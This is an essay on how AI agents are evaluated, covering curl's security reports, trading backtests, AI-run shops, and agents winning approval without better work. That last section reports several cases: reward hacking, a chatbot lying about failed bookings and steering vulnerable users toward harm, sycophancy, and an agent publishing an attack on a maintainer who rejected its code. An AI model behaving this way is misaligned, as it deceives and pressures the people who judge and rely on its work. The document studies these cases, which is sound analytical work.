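Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has written about its security reports for years. Curl's bug bounty received 477 reports between April 2019 and late 2024. The curl team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (15.4%), classed 92 as ordinary bugs and dismissed nearly all the rest.

The share of reports to curl's bug bounty that were confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025, Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Reports with invented or meaningless claims, which he calls "AI slop", took time to disprove, and each report occupied three or four people. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

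Obvious slop can't explain the whole fall in the confirmed share. It made up about 20% of submissions in mid-2025, so removing it would have raised a 5% confirmed share only to about 6%. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled many of the other reporters, less visibly, and that earlier researchers may have already found the easy flaws. He thinks the money attracted bad reports, but Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful rise in volume, so money alone doesn't explain the bad reports.

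curl moved its reporting to GitHub when the rewards ended, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without paying. One reason was that GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports, as Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again*.

By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. Nearly all the reports involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away some bad reporters, but when a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that only the tools had changed. In an informal poll, maintainers of Django, Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and other projects told him they saw the same trend, and curl's decision about rewards could hardly have affected those projects.

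AI had already been useful to curl during the bad period. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports that Stenberg told a conference in February that language models sometimes found flaws other tools had missed. Later scans by AI companies and their partners also produced confirmed flaws, though far fewer than they claimed:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to a post by Stenberg that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. curl's team confirmed one, classed one as an ordinary bug and found three false positives.
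- A security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, listed 22 issues of varying severity. By 12 June the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, as Stenberg writes in *Daniel's week*.
- Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

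The same scanner had found a much more serious flaw in September, which curl's team confirmed within hours and rated high-severity. In May, Stenberg had written that curl's last high-severity flaw dated from 2023.

Better reports did not make curl's programme easier to run. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, Stenberg writes in *The pressure*. At a 15% confirmation rate, that is about one real vulnerability a week, up from roughly one a month before 2025. The project stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, so an evaluator relying on its verdicts would have had none that month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly curl's best decision in a long while.

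Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Other agents can now read these reports before the team fixes the flaws, so a later report of the same flaw is weaker evidence that an agent found it independently.

### Why the rejected reports matter

Three common measures of a bounty hunter use different denominators, or none:

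acceptance rate = accepted reports ÷ submitted reports

findings per dollar = accepted reports ÷ running cost

total payout = sum of the awards

In the following made-up example, low-severity flaws earn $500 and high-severity ones $5,000. System B finds two high-severity flaws, and everything else is low.

| System | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Running cost | Findings per $1,000 | Total payout |
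|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 10 | 50% | $1,000 | 10 | $5,000 |
| B | 400 | 20 | 5% | $4,000 | 5 | $19,000 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 15% | $500 | 30 | $7,500 |

Each system comes first on one measure. B is last on the other two, but it would lead any ranking by payout, and its developer could truthfully say in a press release that it found the most flaws. Readers would need to know about its 380 rejected reports to see that programmes had to read 20 reports for each one they accepted.

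As with pull requests, an operator can raise the acceptance rate by holding back doubtful findings, so an evaluator needs to publish the number held back as well as the number rejected.

A total count of rejected reports isn't enough either, because a report that duplicates a real flaw and one that invents a flaw both earn nothing. Of OSS Scanner's 45 claims about curl, 11% were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified something that needed fixing. curl had also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability by then, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Comparing that 11% with curl's older rates would require judging the old and new reports by the same rule, which is possible only where a project has published its rejected reports.

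## Do results on past market data hold in live markets?

A backtest is a replay evaluation for trading. The evaluator runs a strategy on recorded prices as if the strategy had been trading at the time. Suppose an AI agent reads the news up to Monday's close and decides to buy $5,000 of Apple shares. The evaluator credits the agent with the shares at Tuesday's opening price and works out the profit or loss when the agent sells.

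Testing on past market data is a better replay than SWE-bench in one respect, because the market record shows every share's price on every day, regardless of who bought it. The evaluator therefore knows roughly what any choice would have earned, provided the agent's order is too small to move the price. But the agent, or the person testing it, may also already know how prices moved.

### How hindsight gets into a backtest

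A language model may remember prices from its training data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 is a perfect ranking, and random guesses would average 0). It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always choosing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was too close to zero to rule out random guessing.

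News can also reach the agent too early. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, which pairs a headline from 16:05 with a closing price set at 16:00. Wang tried a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

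Evaluators also introduce hindsight when they choose what to trade. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's large US companies. An equal investment in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The difference comes from survivorship bias, because the list contains companies that stayed large. A related problem, data snooping, arises when researchers try many combinations of shares, dates and prompts, since some will do well by luck.

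### How much of the profit survives?

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 companies during six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024. In a separate quiz of 2,000 questions about past markets, GPT-4o and two other models averaged 85% on prices and 93% on how shares had reacted to events.

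The models had clearly memorized a lot, but that may not explain the whole drop. Two half-years with the same market return can differ in many other ways, and strategies often do worse on data their designers haven't seen. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), which studied investment strategies in general rather than AI agents, found that the average volatility-adjusted return fell from 4.1% before launch to 1.0% over the first 12 live months.

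*DatedGPT* (2026) isolates the effect of memory better, by comparing models trained only on text from before the test period with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised one model's average return from 0.283% to 0.330%, or about a sixth, and another's from 0.059% to 0.097%, but a third model showed no such pattern. These models scored the sentiment of news and did not run a portfolio, so an agent that remembers actual prices might gain more. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) suppressed remembered outcomes while models were answering, and the largest correction to a model's average backtest return was −67.1%. The effect of memory evidently varies widely with the model and the test.

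Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, focused on the choice of shares and dates. The original tests of these agents were small. FinMem's, for example, covered five shares for six months, and its developers reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the Tesla test, FinMem gained 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. On Netflix, however, even the gain FinMem's developers originally reported was smaller than the gain from holding the shares.

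They then built FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers 2004 to 2024. It picks shares from the S&P 500's membership at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year on average, compared with 4.5% for an agent called FinAgent and −0.1% for another called FinMem. When the system picked shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%), but it took much more risk for each point of return. If the models had memorized data from some of these years, that should have improved their results, so memorization can't explain the poor returns. A fair objection is that FINSABER tested only two agent designs, on models that are now old.

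Wang's benchmark covers newer models. It replays market data from 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, and Wang ran six models through it for a total of 91 runs. Wang estimated each run's alpha, the part of the return left after subtracting what the agent earned by holding the market or a common investment style, such as growth shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

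A year of returns is too noisy for that result alone to rule out modest skill, so Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average; chance would put them at the 50th. In tests with two of the models, removing the headlines didn't reduce returns either. The six models did not include the largest commercial ones, which could do better.

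Evaluators can prevent a model from using remembered prices by testing it only on dates after its training cutoff. StockBench did this with data from March to July 2025, and most of its agents failed to beat a buy-and-hold strategy, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). But the period after the cutoff is short, so these tests have little statistical power, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out.

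### What the recorded price leaves out

A simple backtest fills every order at the recorded price and may ignore fees. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the agent offers $99. If the price briefly touches $99, the backtest counts a purchase, though in a real market other buyers might have been ahead in the queue. A live order is most likely to go through if the price keeps falling, so the agent would tend to buy shares that then lose value and miss the ones that rebound.

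*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) models this more carefully for Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It replays the recorded lists of waiting orders, charges fees, and distinguishes orders that wait from orders that trade at once. Arora and Malpani found that trading a lot without a good reason can lose money to costs. But the traders in the recording can't respond to the agent's orders.

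With large orders, that response matters a great deal. Wang's benchmark estimates it with a square-root rule:

price impact = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily trading volume)

Take a strategy that gains 1% per trade on paper, from buying a share and selling it later. The share typically moves 2% a day, investors trade $50 million of it daily, and other costs take 0.05% on each side. An order of $500,000 is 1% of the daily volume, so it moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. The agent pays 0.2% more when it buys and receives 0.2% less when it sells, which leaves 1% − 0.1% − 0.4% = 0.5%. At other sizes the result is:

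| Order size | Share of daily volume | Lost to price impact | Gain left | Profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.86% | $43 |
| $500,000 | 1% | 0.40% | 0.50% | $2,500 |
| $1,125,000 | 2.25% | 0.60% | 0.30% | $3,375 |
| $2,000,000 | 4% | 0.80% | 0.10% | $2,000 |
| $4,500,000 | 9% | 1.20% | −0.30% | −$13,500 |

Profit peaks at an order size of about $1.1 million. A backtest that ignores costs would show a $45,000 profit on the largest order, which actually loses money. A live trial with a $10,000 account wouldn't show the problem either, because its orders in such a share are too small.

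### Live trials, with real money and on paper

Some live trials let the AI trade real money. In others it trades on paper, meaning it sees current prices but the evaluator records its orders without placing them. Because the outcomes haven't happened yet, the AI can't remember them. But paper trading, like a backtest, leaves doubt about whether the market would have filled the orders and how much they would have moved prices.

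The best-known real-money trial is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, which gives each model $10,000. Models traded cryptocurrency in its first season, which ended in November 2025, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes four later contests in US technology shares. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues had models trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers DX Terminal Pro, where thousands of users funded their own agents to trade 12 memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies). The largest comparison of models in simulated trading is Yu, Li and You's *LiveTradeBench* (2025).

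| Trial | Money | Length | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | Real | Just over 2 weeks | 6 models | 2 made money; combined loss of 30% |
| Alpha Arena, US shares | Real | 2 weeks | 8 models in 4 contests | 6 of 32 results in profit; combined loss of about a third |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | Real | 57 days | 6 models | All lost, by 16% to 31% |
| DX Terminal Pro | Real | 21 days | 3,505 agents on one model | No sign that agents could predict prices |
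| LiveTradeBench, US shares | Paper | 50 trading days | 21 models | All gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Paper | 50 trading days | 21 models | 4 gained; results from −58% to +21% |

The paper-trading results for shares look much better than the real-money results, but the markets, dates and rules all differed. All 21 models made money, most likely because the shares they could buy went up. Paper trading doesn't guarantee good results. DX Terminal Pro's successor, which traded mostly on paper from June to August 2026, lost money.

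None of these trials ran the same agent through a backtest and a live market over the same period, which would be the cleanest test of whether backtest results hold live. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) makes this point about its own replay of prediction-market decisions. The replay holds the forecasts fixed and tests only how to trade on them, whereas Prediction Arena tests the whole agent. Comparing the two fairly would require giving Prediction Arena's agents the same archived decisions.

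### Why a few weeks rarely separate skill from luck

In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4.1 earned the highest return on shares, 6.25%. Its returns had an annual volatility of 10.5%, so over 50 of the year's roughly 252 trading days, chance alone would typically move the result by 10.5% × √(50 ÷ 252) = 4.7 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst of the 21 models.

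The models traded the same shares over the same days, so they shared part of their luck. But even if their returns had a correlation of 0.9, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 5.6 points between first and last place among 21 equally skilled models. That is more than the gap Yu, Li and You observed.

They argue that the agents were not guessing at random, because returns fell when they delayed each agent's trades. On Polymarket, the delay cost about 2%. This is some evidence that the agents used current information, although most of them lost money there. For shares, however, a two-day delay slightly improved returns.

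Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility. An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of trading before its average return is two standard errors above zero. An agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years. Few AI models stay in use that long. Even for the runs on Wang's leaderboard, the median width of the 95% interval for the ratio was 3.9. An interval of that width around a measured ratio of 1 would run from about −1 to 3.

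The model's own randomness adds to this, and most live trials run each model only once. In Wang's experiments, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

Alpha Arena's rankings also changed quickly. GPT-5 came last in the first season, and its successor GPT-5.1 came second in the next one a month later, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Grok 4.20 won that second season and made money in all four contests. These appear to be the share contests that Business Standard describes. If so, Grok earned four of the six profits. That is more impressive than a single win, but all four contests covered the same two weeks.

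A good result is also easy to find if enough models compete. Business Standard cites a blog that tracked 11 trading arenas and found that at least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report a best return of 6.02%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it comes from three days of paper trading.

Large losses across all the models are harder to attribute to luck, especially when agents pay costs on every trade. In one Alpha Arena contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. But losses also vary between markets. Prediction Arena's six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they started four weeks later and could choose from many more contracts.

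Some researchers therefore score how an agent works as well as what it earns. *LiveMACE* (2026) had five models paper trade for about 30 days and rated their use of tools and memory, rule-following and collaboration. GPT-5.4 scored highest on tools (0.894 out of 1) and lowest on collaboration (0.265). Such scores can reveal that an agent breaks its risk limits long before its returns do, but a good score doesn't mean the agent will make money.

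### AI-run shops

An AI that sells goods gets many small results instead of making a few large bets. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reprints part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The AI chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs handled the goods.

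The first phase of Anthropic's AI-run store lasted a month and lost money. Employees persuaded the AI to sell them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI to run such a business because the AI had made too many mistakes.

For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added tools such as customer-management software, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The models and tools changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The customers were Anthropic employees, who may be keener than most people to buy from an AI and to trick it. To be viable elsewhere, the shop would also need to make enough profit to cover the cost of running the model and paying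 people to restock the shelves.

Andon Labs also made Vending-Bench, in which an AI runs a vending machine business with simulated customers and suppliers. An evaluator can run it many times and start every model with the same money and stock, which is impossible in a real office. But a simulation is neither a replay nor a live result, since there are no recorded sales to score against and nobody spends real money. The score depends on the designers' assumptions about how customers behave. If no simulated customer pleads for a discount, an agent that would give away tungsten cubes in a real office can still make a healthy profit.

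## Can an AI win approval without doing better work?

An AI can get more merges, payments and good ratings without doing better work by persuading the people who judge it, much as Anthropic's employees persuaded an AI running a shop to sell them tungsten cubes cheaply.

### Measuring acceptance and optimising for it

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of the quality of an AI's work. The measure gets worse when someone uses it to change the AI, either by training on it or by releasing whichever of several versions gets its work accepted most often. Both methods favour anything that raises acceptance, including whatever leads reviewers to accept work they should have rejected. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

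Suppose 60% of an agent's submissions are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 submissions, they accept 54 good and 12 bad. The acceptance rate is 66%, and 18% of the accepted work is bad. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' decisions. Suppose this leaves quality unchanged but makes bad work more convincing, so that reviewers accept 60% of it. They will then accept 54 good submissions and 24 bad ones. Acceptance rises to 78%, and 31% of the accepted work is bad.

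An evaluator who sees only the acceptance rate could easily mistake this for progress. If reviewers still made mistakes at the old rates, an acceptance rate of 78% would mean that 80% of submissions were now good.

An agent can raise its acceptance figures without becoming more capable in several ways:

- It can describe its work persuasively, for example by claiming a speed-up that the code doesn't deliver.
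- It can hide shortcomings, for example by testing only the cases where its code works.
- It can choose easy tasks or lenient reviewers.
- It can submit far more work, which helps if the score is a total.
- It can put pressure on the reviewer.

Persuasion, concealment and pressure all make reviewers accept more bad work, as in the example. The other methods change different numbers:

| Change | Submissions that are good | Acceptance rate | Accepted work that is bad |
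|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60% | 66% | 18% |
| Bad work becomes more convincing | 60% | 78% | 31% |
| Reviewers are more lenient (accept 98% of good work, 48% of bad) | 60% | 78% | 25% |
| Tasks are easier | 80% | 78% | 8% |
| Ten times as many submissions, less care | 20% | 42% | 57% |

Three of these changes produce the same acceptance rate but very different results for the recipients. In the last row the rate falls, but the number of accepted submissions rises from 66 to 420. A ranking by total merges or payouts would reward that change, even though recipients would also read 580 submissions they reject. curl's maintainers have had this problem with a flood of poor security reports.

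### Experiments on misleading evaluators

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

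One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The training signal for the first was a model of human ratings. For the second, it was whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether the work came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed:

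| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, ratings by general chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming experiment, the share of wrong judgements rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as approval did. We would expect this if nearly all the extra approvals went to faulty programs.

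The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed the full set of tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models' answers became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came more from the training signal than from reinforcement learning. It is less clear how far the result applies to maintainers. They have no ten-minute limit and know the project, but they may also have dozens of other pull requests waiting.

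Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

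In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly. It still targeted gullible users when the user descriptions did not say who was gullible.

An average over all users would hardly show such behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, training did not change the model's scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily) and toxic language. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, which makes them harder to target than users. Open-source maintainers are also easier to target than annotators, because an agent can read their past reviews.

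Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic.

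Both experiments used models that are now old and small, but later work has found a similar pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. On a test of political neutrality, the increases were between 4.1% and 9.8%. These results don't prove that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

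*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) looks for the cause of sycophancy in the preference data. It gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. Developers could use these conditions to audit a reward model before training with it.

None of these experiments trained a coding agent on merge decisions, so they don't show how many bad patches an agent trained that way would get past maintainers.

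### Two systems trained on real users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

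Before the release, the update had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it partly measured the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to please people will probably do well on all of them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user might enjoy one flattering reply but tire of the flattery after a week.

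Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its coding model Composer on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two exploits that appeared during this training.

Cursor's model Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

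Part of the reward for Cursor's model Composer depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward; otherwise, Composer would have made far fewer edits.

Both exploits raise a success rate by removing hard cases from it. If an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80, its rate is 80%. If it skips the 20 riskiest edits, and users would have kept 10 of those, its rate rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, but users get 10 fewer useful edits.

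Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because users trying to finish a job will complain or stop using the model's work, whereas cheating in a simulation just raises the score. That is plausible for failures that users can see, but a user may keep a faulty edit without noticing the fault. Cursor's own examples are also weaker support for the argument, because Cursor had been discarding the evidence in one case and found the other through monitoring.

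In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are better signs of quality than a thumbs-up, because people were using the code for their own work. But they are close to the signals Cursor trains on, so they share some of the weakness of OpenAI's test.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

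In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to Matplotlib, the Python plotting library. The change addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" that described a small possible speed-up, according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request.

Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the project had also reserved the issue for new programmers, and that Shambaugh said the code was below standard regardless of who had written it.

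The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and replied to the closure with a link to it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised and continued sending code to other projects.

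Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, but he thinks it would have worked on the right person. He estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, especially when they had seen only its version of events.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. GitHub records show that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own, though someone could have told it earlier to retaliate.

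The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and reported usually sending the agent replies of five to ten words, such as telling it to respond to maintainers itself.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

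Nobody has independently verified the operator's account, and the only public record of the agent's activity is its GitHub actions. Shambaugh, who is well informed but was also the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

There is no evidence that anyone had trained this agent to get pull requests merged. The case shows that a rejected submission can lead to an attack on the reviewer, but not that rewarding merges causes such attacks. If training did reward merges, it would reinforce pressuring maintainers whenever one gave in. A merge won by pressure would look like any other in the project's records.

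### Which safeguards would help?

Blinded review can hide the author from the reviewer and the reviewer from the agent. An agent that doesn't know who will judge its work can't research that person or adapt to their habits. However, blinding doesn't make bad work easier to spot. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and the trained models still misled them. Removing the agent's description of its patch would remove one way to persuade reviewers, but the programs in that study were misleading by themselves.

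Later outcomes, such as bug fixes and reverts, are a useful check on reviewers, but they arrive slowly and become less reliable if developers train models on them. For example, an agent rewarded when its code stays unchanged might learn to write code that people are afraid to edit.

The most direct way to measure the problem is to pay experts to audit a random sample of accepted work, with more time and better tools than the original reviewers had. In the worked example, a large enough audit would show that the share of accepted work that was bad had risen from 18% to 31%. Even with perfect auditors, checking 100 accepted submissions from before the training and 100 from after it would miss the rise almost half the time at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 from before and 200 from after, the audit would miss it about 16% of the time.

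Auditors should also decide what counts as bad before they see the totals. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training against tests that pass some wrong answers, for example, the software could not total the wrong answers until the study's human author had signed the specification.

Auditors also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something was off, but the company released the update anyway. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

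The remaining safeguard is to keep the acceptance signal out of training and use it as an independent check. This works only if the signal used in training doesn't have the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues trained their models on predicted ratings or simple tests, never on the decisions of the people who judged the final work, and the models still learned to mislead those people. Keeping one group of maintainers' decisions out of training would therefore give little protection if the agent had trained on the decisions of another group with similar habits. Developers would also have to avoid using the held-back group's decisions to choose between versions of the agent, since that is a slower way of optimising for the group's approval.

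### Fixed tests can be gamed too

A supporter of live submission could fairly reply that replay has the same problem. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is good evidence for this, because a model trained against two fixed tests learned to pass simple tests without solving the task. SWE-bench's tests may not be much better as a training signal, since often only one of them detects the bug.

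Fixed tests are in some ways easier to exploit than people. A developer can run them millions of times during training, which gives the model many chances to find a weakness. A maintainer can also notice that a passing patch looks strange and reject it for using a trick that nobody had thought to test for.

But faulty tests are much easier to correct than maintainers' mistaken approvals. After strengthening the tests for SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues could rescore the old patches. If an evaluator discovered that an agent had been misleading maintainers, somebody would have to review the merged code again, and the projects may have been using it for months.

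## What does each kind of evaluation cost, and who pays?

The projects would have to do that second review, even though somebody else's experiment had made it necessary. The builders of a replay supply nearly all the labor and money it needs, but much of the labor in a live trial falls to the people who receive the AI's work, many of them volunteers. Running the AI costs money in both cases.

### What a replay costs

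Before scoring patches, the evaluator has to get each old version of the software running again and have experts check that each task is fair. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every task OpenAI kept. If each review took half an hour, they took roughly 2,550 hours in total.

Replays also need repairs. Dan and colleagues' contracted engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro, or about two hours per flagged task. For 45 of those tasks, the reported defect turned out not to exist. Those 404 hours apparently don't include an earlier round, in which an automated audit flagged 387 tasks for revision, or the edits to 340 more in the final review. Some of the faults were mundane, such as a testing tool that started up to 128 processes to run small test files and then crashed.

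Benchmarks keep needing repairs because stronger agents run into faults that weaker ones didn't reach. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only about five months.

The people who make a benchmark pay for this work. They also reuse fixes and tests that open-source contributors wrote, often without pay, but they don't ask those contributors for more of their time.

### What live submission costs

If an evaluator sends 500 pull requests to open-source projects and maintainers spend 30 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 250 hours. Spread evenly over 500 projects, that is half an hour each. If all 500 went to one project with a single volunteer who has five hours a week for it, the reviews would take 50 weeks. Many projects have only one maintainer, as Stenberg said in the talk that Brockmeier reports.

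The live trial takes fewer hours than the 404 spent repairing SWE-Bench Pro, but it tests only one system once. Dan and colleagues used their repaired benchmark to score 11 systems on 642 tasks, a total of 7,062 patches, so the engineers' repair time averages less than three and a half minutes per patch. If a maintainer spent half an hour on each patch, the total would be 3,531 hours.

Thirty minutes per review is an assumption, and actual review times vary widely. A maintainer can close an obviously useless pull request in a minute. At the other extreme, a member of the Node.js project's technical committee submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code. AI-written security reports to curl each took hours to validate, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). If the average were two hours, the 500 pull requests would take 1,000 hours to review.

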